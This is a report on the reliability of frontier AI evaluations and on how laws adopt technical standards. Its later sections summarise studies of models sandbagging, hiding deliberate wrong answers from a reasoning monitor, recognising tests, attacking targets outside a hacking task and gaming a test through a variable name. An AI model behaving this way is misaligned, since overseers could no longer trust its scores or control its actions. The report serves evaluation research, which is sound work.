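SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real projects, with automatic checks that decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those 138 had checks that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and found about 30% of the tasks faulty.

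The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because models often failed them, and models fail when a check rejects correct solutions. Faults of this kind were therefore more likely among these problems than in SWE-bench Verified as a whole, so the figure does not show that most of the benchmark is broken.

At least 82 of the 138 audited problems were faulty. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the full set of 500 would be about 16%. The true rate may be higher, but the audit can't show by how much. Some checks may accept wrong solutions, and those faults would mostly be among the problems that models pass, which OpenAI did not select. A random sample would give a better estimate of the rate. If 20% of the 500 problems were faulty, an audit of 100 chosen at random would normally give a figure within about 7 percentage points of that.

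FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch issued a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, though these errors did not necessarily change any model's score. The hardest level, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43. Two laboratories that test the same model on different versions could get different scores without either making a mistake, so a standard has to name the version.

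Faults that reject correct answers are worse in a safety test than in marketing, because they make a model look less capable than it is. If 16% of the tasks in the invented cyber suite were impossible to pass, a model would have to complete about 71% of the working tasks to get an official score of 60%. A trial between laboratories would not reveal this error, just as it would not reveal a poor harness that the laboratories shared.

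### Tests that models outgrow

When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models from each other. OpenAI, which rounds the score to 98%, also said Astra had reached the test's ceiling.

METR's time horizon measurements have a similar problem. Its test suite contains few tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above that length are unreliable. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are extrapolations well beyond what the tasks can support. Long tasks are slow to make because someone has to measure how long a person takes to complete them.

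These may be extreme cases, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and its human authors checked and revised it.) ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. If a standard had named FrontierMath Tier 4 on the day the test launched and kept it until a five-year review, the test would have been saturated for almost four of those years. If the committee had needed 15 months after the launch to agree on the text, the test would already have been obsolete when the standard was published.

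A saturated test can still support a simple limit such as the 60% threshold. But the regulator can't tell from the score whether next year's model is slightly or vastly more capable, so it couldn't base stricter duties for more dangerous models on the test. If every new model exceeds the threshold, the test also can't help the regulator decide which of them need the most attention.

The obvious solution is to put the requirement and the rules for building a valid test in the standard's main text, and to name the current suite in a separate list, revised perhaps once a year. Each change of suite would need a new threshold. To set it, the body in charge could run the same models through the old and new suites and see which new score corresponds to 60% on the old one. This works only if both suites measure the same skill, and only while some models still score near 60% on the old suite, which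 leaves little time when a test lasts 14 months.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The network of government institutes has come closest to comparing laboratories. An early joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A third exercise tested agents. The network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

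One half of that exercise tested whether two AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes from the other countries marked the results in their own languages. The exercise therefore compared marking more than it compared laboratories. Two other AI models also marked every run as safe or unsafe. One disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

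Many of the disputes were about what counts as a failure. In some runs, an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human markers called this a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some of the AI judges passed it because the harm was never completed. The AI judges were generally more lenient than people, though in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter. The human markers also differed among themselves, with some forcing every run into pass or fail and others more readily marking a run as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues base each language's result on a single run per model, and warn against reading much into small differences.

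The other half of the exercise dealt with hacking. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks from two existing test suites. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task, and then each varied something different. The results were more encouraging than the ARC-AGI-3 scores would suggest. Neither changing the agent's prompt nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process brought almost no improvement. Making output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The choice of test suite had the largest effect.

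These results probably don't show that harnesses are unimportant. Both models were weak on the harder suite, where they may have lacked the skill to benefit from better conditions. The tools also overlapped so much that losing one made little difference. The exercise also found considerable ordinary variation between attempts at the same task. On the easier suite of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 tasks, and the other for 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

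Singapore and South Korea went further in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how both countries' institutes tested the same three models on the same 12 office scenarios, such as sending welcome emails to new staff without revealing passwords from the files. The institutes used the same marking criteria and AI judge, but each wrote its own testing software and ran every scenario ten times with every model. The table below gives the share of correctness criteria that the models met on the six scenarios designed in Korea.

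| Model | Tested in Singapore | Tested in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| B | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| C | 89.7% | 74.2% |

Model A ranked last in Singapore and first in Korea. Safety scores on these scenarios were more stable. Each model's two scores were within 5 points of each other, and Model B was the safest in both countries. A stricter measure was the share of runs in which a model did everything correctly and safely. It allows six comparisons between the institutes, one for each of the three models on each of two sets of six scenarios. The results were less than 5 points apart in five comparisons, but in the sixth, Model B scored 58.3% in Singapore and 35.0% in Korea. Chance variation between runs would seldom produce a gap that large, although it may have contributed, since this is the largest of six gaps.

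A small difference in the rules explains part of the disagreement. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, and both left unfinished runs out of the calculation. On the Korean scenarios, Singapore dropped eight of Model C's 60 runs, while Korea dropped none. Model C was fully correct in 65.4% of the remaining runs in Singapore and 50.0% in Korea. If the eight unfinished runs count as failures, Singapore's figure falls to 56.7% and the gap shrinks by more than half. This can't explain Model B's 23-point gap, because neither institute dropped any runs in that comparison.

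Baek and colleagues conclude from the scores that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software. They deliberately kept the differences to see the same problem under different conditions. Their study therefore shows what happens when laboratories share scenarios and criteria but not a complete method. It can't provide the reproducibility figure a regulator would need for a limit, and two laboratories would be too few anyway.

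Marking improved a good deal after the 2025 exercise. The two institutes broke each task into 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained an API key, rather than whether it contained anything sensitive. People who checked a sample of runs agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of these questions for Singapore and 95.6% for Korea. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because one wrong answer among ten can change the verdict on a whole run. In Singapore's sample, agreement on whole runs was 91.7%, which still looks better than in 2025.

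The remaining disputes were mostly about interpretation. In one run an agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing secrets, but it read only the titles. The AI judge gave it credit for safe behaviour, but the human marker decided that the agent had never faced the risk, so the question did not apply. A regulator might well prefer the human marker's answer, because an agent can otherwise earn a good safety score by failing to do the work.

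### Guidance from NIST

NIST produced two documents on these problems in 2026. One, the draft guide AI 800-2, covers how to run a benchmark. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) outlines the draft guide's three stages: choosing the objective and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The institutes' guide builds on AI 800-2 and adds advice for outside testers, who should check an automatic grader against human judgement on a representative sample. If they adjust the prompts, they should record each change, the reason and its effect on the score.

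This advice would prevent many of the mix-ups described above, but it covers only part of what a safety standard needs. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or how to interpret results, although the Network notes that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents. The guide is therefore most complete for question-and-answer tests, whereas a cyber limit would depend mainly on tests of agents.

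The second NIST document, AI 800-3, is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should state the assumptions behind a score and estimate its uncertainty properly. They tried this approach on 22 models and three well-known benchmarks of science questions, reasoning and multilingual knowledge, according to Future Ethics' summary in *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*.

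They correct a confusion between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, which Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* also points out. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of questions from which the test questions are sampled, so any estimate of it carries a sampling error, like the 3.5 points calculated earlier for the 200-task cyber suite. A developer overstates its confidence if it reports only the variation between runs and then makes a claim about the model's general ability.

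To estimate such quantities, Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which treat the questions as a random sample with varying difficulty. A simple version looks like this:

> log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

A model with an ability of 1 has about a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and about a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Testers can fit the equation to many models and questions at once to estimate how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from repeated runs. If most of it comes from the questions, they should add questions instead of rerunning the same ones. The difficulty estimates may also help testers find faulty questions. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass is worth checking.

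The equation could also include a term for the laboratory, but only if several laboratories supplied results. Statistics cannot correct for a poor test harness.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data kept hidden from them beforehand, starting with models that handle both images and text. Hiding the questions makes memorised answers less likely, but also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors like those in SWE-bench Verified.

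### What a written protocol would fix

A protocol that every laboratory follows would remove some of these inconsistencies and leave others untouched.

| Source of inconsistency | Effect of a written protocol |
|---|---|
| Different harnesses, effort settings or time limits | Removes most of it, once the protocol names them |
| Different versions of the questions | Removes it |
| Different treatment of rule-breaking or unfinished runs | Removes it, except for disputes over which runs broke the rules |
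| Different verdicts from markers | Reduces it, especially with narrow yes-or-no questions |
| Varying output from the same model | Leaves it, though a set number of runs makes it measurable |
| Faulty questions | Leaves them, and spreads the same error to every laboratory |
| Questions that have become too easy | Leaves them |

The biggest gaps on record, shown in the top half of the table, include the 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 and the jump from 11 to 270 hours. They come from choices that a committee writing a standard could settle in a few sentences. The committee would still have to choose well, because a fixed harness can go out of date just as questions do. If a protocol had fixed the harness OpenAI complained about, the scores would have been consistent but only about a third of what GPT-5.6 Sol could achieve with two ordinary settings. A sensible protocol might therefore require two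 scores, one from a fixed harness for comparison and one from the best set-up the testers can find, and specify which one the limit applies to.

The committee would also have to pay to find out whether the protocol works. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's best run with the Standard harness. At that price, a trial the size of the invented example, with five laboratories doing four runs each, would cost around $520,000 for one model on one test. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but about a twentieth of the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

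In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that developers routinely withhold the prompts, scoring rules and model versions that outsiders would need to rerun a safety test, especially for the claims that matter most. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. For papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, they propose that a confidential panel or approved auditors examine such materials in private. If that is impossible, researchers could still describe the test, but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

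## Whether test results show how dangerous a model is

A test score can justify a limit on a model only if three inferences hold, and agreement between laboratories doesn't establish any of them. The score has to show that the model has a capability, such as finding the fault in a failed virology experiment. That capability has to make harm more likely, for example by helping someone who could not otherwise produce a virus. The added harm has to be serious enough to justify setting a threshold at a particular score.

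Biology is probably the best example because it has both written tests and a laboratory trial with people. Frontier models answer virology questions better than most virologists, but models from mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory.

### What written tests measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help novices create known biological threats, the capability level OpenAI calls "High". All four consist of questions about laboratory work. Two focus on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down.

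| Test | Threshold, from experts' scores | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High. The tacit knowledge test is above the threshold only because OpenAI counts the 16 of 60 questions that Astra declined to answer fully as correct, to get a cautious upper bound. The thresholds are also rough. Three of them are the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, and OpenAI had only 12 experts for the unpublished protocols, so that threshold depends on the scores of two or three people.

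A bigger problem is that these thresholds compare the model with experts who answer questions, whereas the High level concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. OpenAI links the two by hypothesising that practical skill and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for novices. This hypothesis is plausible, but written test scores can't confirm it.

Research benchmarks often have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity (whether they measure the right property). The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts assess the rest. Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete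 real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers academic papers up to 2024, not developers' own tests for dangerous skills, which may be better in some respects. For example, all four of OpenAI's biology tests have a human baseline, compared with about a third of the benchmarks in the review.

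The review gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from mathematics exams that students sit without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. An expert who writes a virology question also makes the problem easier for the model, by describing it in the right terms and leaving out irrelevant details, whereas a novice whose cells are dying may not know what to ask.

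### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good answers from models turn into successful laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet without AI tools. Participants received no protocol and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

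The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%).

The models may still have made a difference despite this near-tie. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

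Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the gap could still be chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. An analysis devised after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

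The records of the participants' work suggest why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and a novice is unlikely to notice such errors. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

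The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available to the participants only on day 28, and no published trial of this kind appears to cover a model from 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or combine the steps into one project.

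Evidence of this quality is rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a study for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model. The study assessed only these written plans, so it didn't test whether people could carry them out.

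### From harm to a threshold

Neither the written tests nor the trial can show where a threshold should be. The tests produce scores but no estimate of harm. The trial estimates how much AI helps, but mostly for one generation of models, so it doesn't show how the help grows as scores rise. A committee that wanted to set the threshold at 50% on a virology test would need to know what novices can do with models that score 30%, 50% and 70%. That would take several trials, each probably larger than this one.

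It would also have to estimate how much harm the extra help would cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a novice causes an outbreak, and that the outbreak would kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the trial's estimate for a single laboratory task applied to the whole project, which is a generous assumption, AI would add about 42 expected deaths a year. At the top of the estimate's interval it would add 162, and at the bottom it would prevent 26. The result depends as much on the 1 in 10,000 chance as on the trial's estimate, and no laboratory trial can measure that chance. Someone must then decide how many expected deaths are acceptable in return for a useful model.

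OpenAI's thresholds for its "Critical" level, which covers helping experts develop new kinds of threat, are more openly based on judgement. In one test, a model predicts how small changes affect the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says this threshold is difficult to set, and based it on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't connect 0.60 to any estimated amount of harm. Such a threshold may be good enough for deciding when a model needs closer study, but it is a weak basis for allowing or forbidding a release.

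### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A model can't easily score well on a good test without the skill it measures, but a low score doesn't always mean the model lacks that skill. The testers may have written poor prompts, given the model too little time or chosen a harness that limited it. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability.

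Suppose one new model in five has a dangerous skill, and 5% of models without it score high because of a fault in the test. How much can be learned from a score then depends on how often testers bring out the skill in models that have it. The percentages in this table are again invented.

| Share of skilled models in which testers bring out the skill | Chance of the skill after a high score | Chance of the skill after a low score |
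|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 10% |
| 95% | 83% | 1% |

Before the test, the chance was 20%. With weak elicitation, a low score only halves it, while a high score nearly quadruples it. Better elicitation hardly changes what a high score means, but it makes a low score far more informative. A developer that wants to use a low score as evidence of safety should therefore have to show how hard its testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

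The Astra card reports a score of 0% that almost certainly doesn't measure skill. In a test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the instructions didn't specify the number. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Guessing one candidate each time should give about 20%, so Astra probably scored zero because of how it answered, perhaps by naming several candidates or none. The test could also produce scores that were too high, because some unfinished versions of the model worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software.

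A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes did this to keep capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. OpenAI later instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This shows that Astra can sandbag unnoticed when instructed to, but not that it does so on its own. OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried.

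### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In tests of skill, it distorts the results only if the model then holds back. It is a more serious problem in tests of behaviour, which are meant to show what the model does when it believes the stakes are real.

Astra's written reasoning often mentions that it may be in a test. In Apollo Research's evaluation, this happened in 41.1% of samples at extra high reasoning effort (compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5) and 50.6% at maximum effort. Because of these rates and its three days of testing, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. These figures come from different tests and models, so they don't show a trend.

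Other developers have the same problem. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised such awareness significantly more than earlier models did. If models don't always mention this awareness, counting the times they do gives only a minimum. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated that model's evaluation awareness. It adds that the AI graders came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

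Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be switched on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and was sometimes right. If it attacks only what it correctly believes to be simulated, the result overstates the danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

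### The comparison with car emissions

Car regulators have had to deal with products that detect their tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signals such as steering and speed. The software ran the full pollution controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The European Union was already preparing a road test, in which a car drives in ordinary traffic with measuring equipment on board, and made it compulsory for new models from 2017. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because measurements there are less exact.

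The closest equivalent for Astra is a simulated deployment. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as getting round security controls, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The simulation was more realistic than most tests, but the models' reasoning still sometimes showed awareness that they were being evaluated. This happened in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from several models. When a judge had to pick the genuine run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen about 50% of the time.

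The comparison with cars shows why a regulator should want evidence from ordinary use, but the two cases differ in several ways. A road test measures a car in actual use, while a replayed task is still a simulation. The road test also measures the same gases as the laboratory test, and medical research has shown that those gases are harmful, whereas OpenAI's monitor records what another model classifies as misbehaviour.

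Pollution is also continuous, so testers can learn a lot from an hour or two of driving, whereas the worst AI failures may be very rare. The monitor gave neither model a flag at its highest severity level, but zero cases in 54,218 tasks are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, at 95% confidence. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 55 cases daily, assuming the monitor misses nothing and the tasks are typical. A sample of OpenAI employees' work would also contain almost no misuse by people planning an attack. Monitoring real customers' use would be closer to a road test, but it starts only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened.

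Blame also differs, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the emissions test, while evaluation awareness can arise in training without anyone intending it. Investigators could find Volkswagen's code, but evaluation awareness is not a separate piece of code that developers could remove.

### Memorised answers and secret questions

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test material. It weakens high scores, which are otherwise more trustworthy than low ones. In the invented example with 60% elicitation, 5% of the models without the skill scored high, and a high score raised the chance that a model has the skill from 20% to 75%. If memorised answers let 40% of those models score high, a high score would raise the chance to only 27%.

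Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. Such recall would spoil a test of whether the model can work out a new attack, but it would also help a criminal attack an out-of-date browser. Whether it counts as contamination depends on which skill the requirement is about.

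OpenAI checked the result using software flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Fresh questions are a good remedy in areas where new ones keep appearing, as they do with software flaws. They stop being useful once the next model has trained on them, so testers have to keep collecting more.

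The alternative is to keep the questions secret. NIST launched a programme that does this in July, called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). A data owner supplies an unpublished dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests. NIST plans to publish the scores, with their uncertainty, on a public leaderboard (NIST, 2026). The programme opened with three tests and results from a single model, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks. The first three tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none is about severe risks.

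NIST's *FAQs* say that it will protect the data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. They also warn against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new data. Keeping the questions secret stops models from memorising the answers, but it does not show that a test measures the right thing. And if a model runs only on its developer's computers, testers have to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy.

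The main drawback of a secret test is that outsiders can't check it for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has never published its 60 questions on tacit knowledge, so biologists outside the project can't judge whether the questions are sound or whether 80% is a sensible threshold. The problem is worse with the classified US cyber benchmark. The confidential review that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for research papers would reduce it. A testing body could also publish old questions once it has replaced them, except perhaps in tests about weapons.

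## How laws give force to outside technical standards

When a law refers to a technical standard, the tests in that standard can decide whether a company may sell a product, even if the tests are faulty. The standard's force depends on how the law refers to it. The weakest kind of reference only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside standards. Alternatively, an authority may keep a list of standards that it accepts as evidence of compliance, or the law may presume that anyone who follows a listed standard complies. The strongest kind incorporates the standard into the law and makes it compulsory.

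| Route | Example | Who has to prove what | When the standard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to describe | California's S.B. 53 | The state has to prove that the description is missing or false, or that the developer broke its own framework | Nothing happens until the developer revises its framework |
| Official list | Recognised standards of the US Food and Drug Administration | The manufacturer has to prove that its device is safe, and can use the standard for part of the proof | The agency decides whether to accept the new edition |
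| Presumption of conformity | Harmonised standards in the EU | The authority has to prove that a product breaks the law even though it meets the standard | The Commission has to assess and cite the new edition |
| Incorporation | US federal safety rules | The regulator has to prove that the company did not follow the standard | The old edition stays binding until the regulator amends the rule |

The table lists standards from those a company can most easily ignore to those it can't ignore at all. The burden of proof follows a different order. Companies gain most from the EU's presumption, because the authority has to make the case against them and they can still comply in another way, which incorporation doesn't allow.

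### California's duty to describe

S.B. 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't name any standard. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had considered a standard and found it unsuitable, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

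The duty becomes stronger once a developer commits to a particular standard. S.B. 53 also sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that break their own frameworks. If a framework promises to run cyber tests under a particular standard, California's attorney general can enforce that promise. However, this gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

A revised standard has no automatic effect under S.B. 53. The developer must review its framework once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the revised framework with a justification. A developer could therefore keep using an old edition of a standard for years, as long as it discloses this in its framework.

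### The FDA's list of recognised standards

Under a 1997 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews outside standards for medical devices and publishes a list of those it recognises, which now has well over a thousand entries. A manufacturer that follows a recognised standard can submit a declaration of conformity in place of some of its test data. The maker of a new heart monitor, for example, might declare that the device meets IEC 60601-1, the main international standard for the electrical safety of medical equipment. The FDA can still ask for the data behind the declaration.

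The manufacturer still bears the burden of proof for the device as a whole. For example, a declaration that the monitor won't give anyone a shock is not evidence that it detects an irregular heartbeat. Manufacturers may also use other methods if they can persuade the agency that these work.

When a standards body issues a new edition, the FDA decides whether to recognise it, and usually allows a transition period in which it accepts declarations of conformity to either edition. Anyone can ask the agency to recognise a standard, and a 2016 law requires it to answer within 60 days and publish its reasons.

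The FDA can also recognise only part of a standard, which would be useful for AI. A regulator might accept a standard's instructions for setting up a harness and reporting results, but reject its task suite as too easy. The FDA's list works well for electrical safety because laboratories already know how to measure leaking current consistently, but a similar list for frontier AI would probably start with standards for processes and reports.

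### Incorporation, and fixed or automatic references

When a binding rule incorporates an outside text by reference, that text has the same force as if the regulator had printed it in full in the rule. NHTSA did this with J963, the engineers' specification for crash-test dummies, so the specification's faults became faults in the rule. If J963 had only been on a list of accepted methods, carmakers could have proposed a better dummy.

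A law can refer to one edition of a standard, usually identified by its year (a fixed reference), or to whichever edition is the latest (an automatic reference). US federal agencies can incorporate only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, so a later revision has no effect until the agency amends its rule.

Either kind of reference would cause problems for the hypothetical 60% cyber limit. A fixed reference would tie the law to a test suite that soon becomes too easy for new models. An automatic reference would let the standards body replace the suite with a harder one, but a model that scored 70% on the old tasks might score 40% on the new ones, and its developer could then release it without safeguards. The standards body would have relaxed the law, perhaps unintentionally, without a decision by any public authority.

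Fixed references therefore seem better for any requirement with a number in it, provided that someone can update them quickly. They also need checking, because if the cited standard refers to a second standard without giving a year, part of the rule can still change when the second one does.

The EU uses fixed references. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1736* (2026), on digital product passports, lists six standards, each with its year. Updating such a list can be slow. According to the testing company Intertek (2026), the Commission replaced the 2008 edition of a standard for gymnastic bars with the 2024 edition in April 2026. The new edition had been out for at least 16 months. That delay matters little for gymnastic bars but could be a problem for AI tests, because the FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark lasted for less time than that.

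Old editions can also remain valid for a time after the Commission replaces them. TÜV Rheinland's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1279 on Harmonized Standards for Personal Protective Equipment* (2026) describes a new list under which some earlier references still apply until set withdrawal dates. This gives manufacturers time to adapt, but a similar overlap for a test of dangerous skills would also let developers choose the easier of two editions.

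### The EU route step by step

The process begins when the Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write standards for particular legal requirements. This approach dates from 1985, when EU product laws began to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. For the AI Act, the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

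A committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers. They have no vote and don't write the text, but they explain the law and point out problems early. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

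A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

Each harmonised standard has an annex, known as the Z annex, that maps its clauses to provisions of the law and so sets the limits of the presumption. If the annex links a clause on logging to the legal duty to keep records, a company that follows the clause gets the presumption only for record-keeping. Bisconti and Galisai want this mapping to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

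The Commission then assesses the finished standard. It can hire outside consultants for this, but has chosen to use its own staff for the AI standards, with a checklist designed for the consultants. The checklist includes these criteria:

- The text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of the company.

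Many tests of frontier models would have trouble meeting the second criterion, because different laboratories can get very different results from the same test. The third criterion is also an awkward fit, because the first AI standard to complete the process covers how a company manages quality. The Commission presumably accepted it because the AI Act requires companies to have a quality management system.

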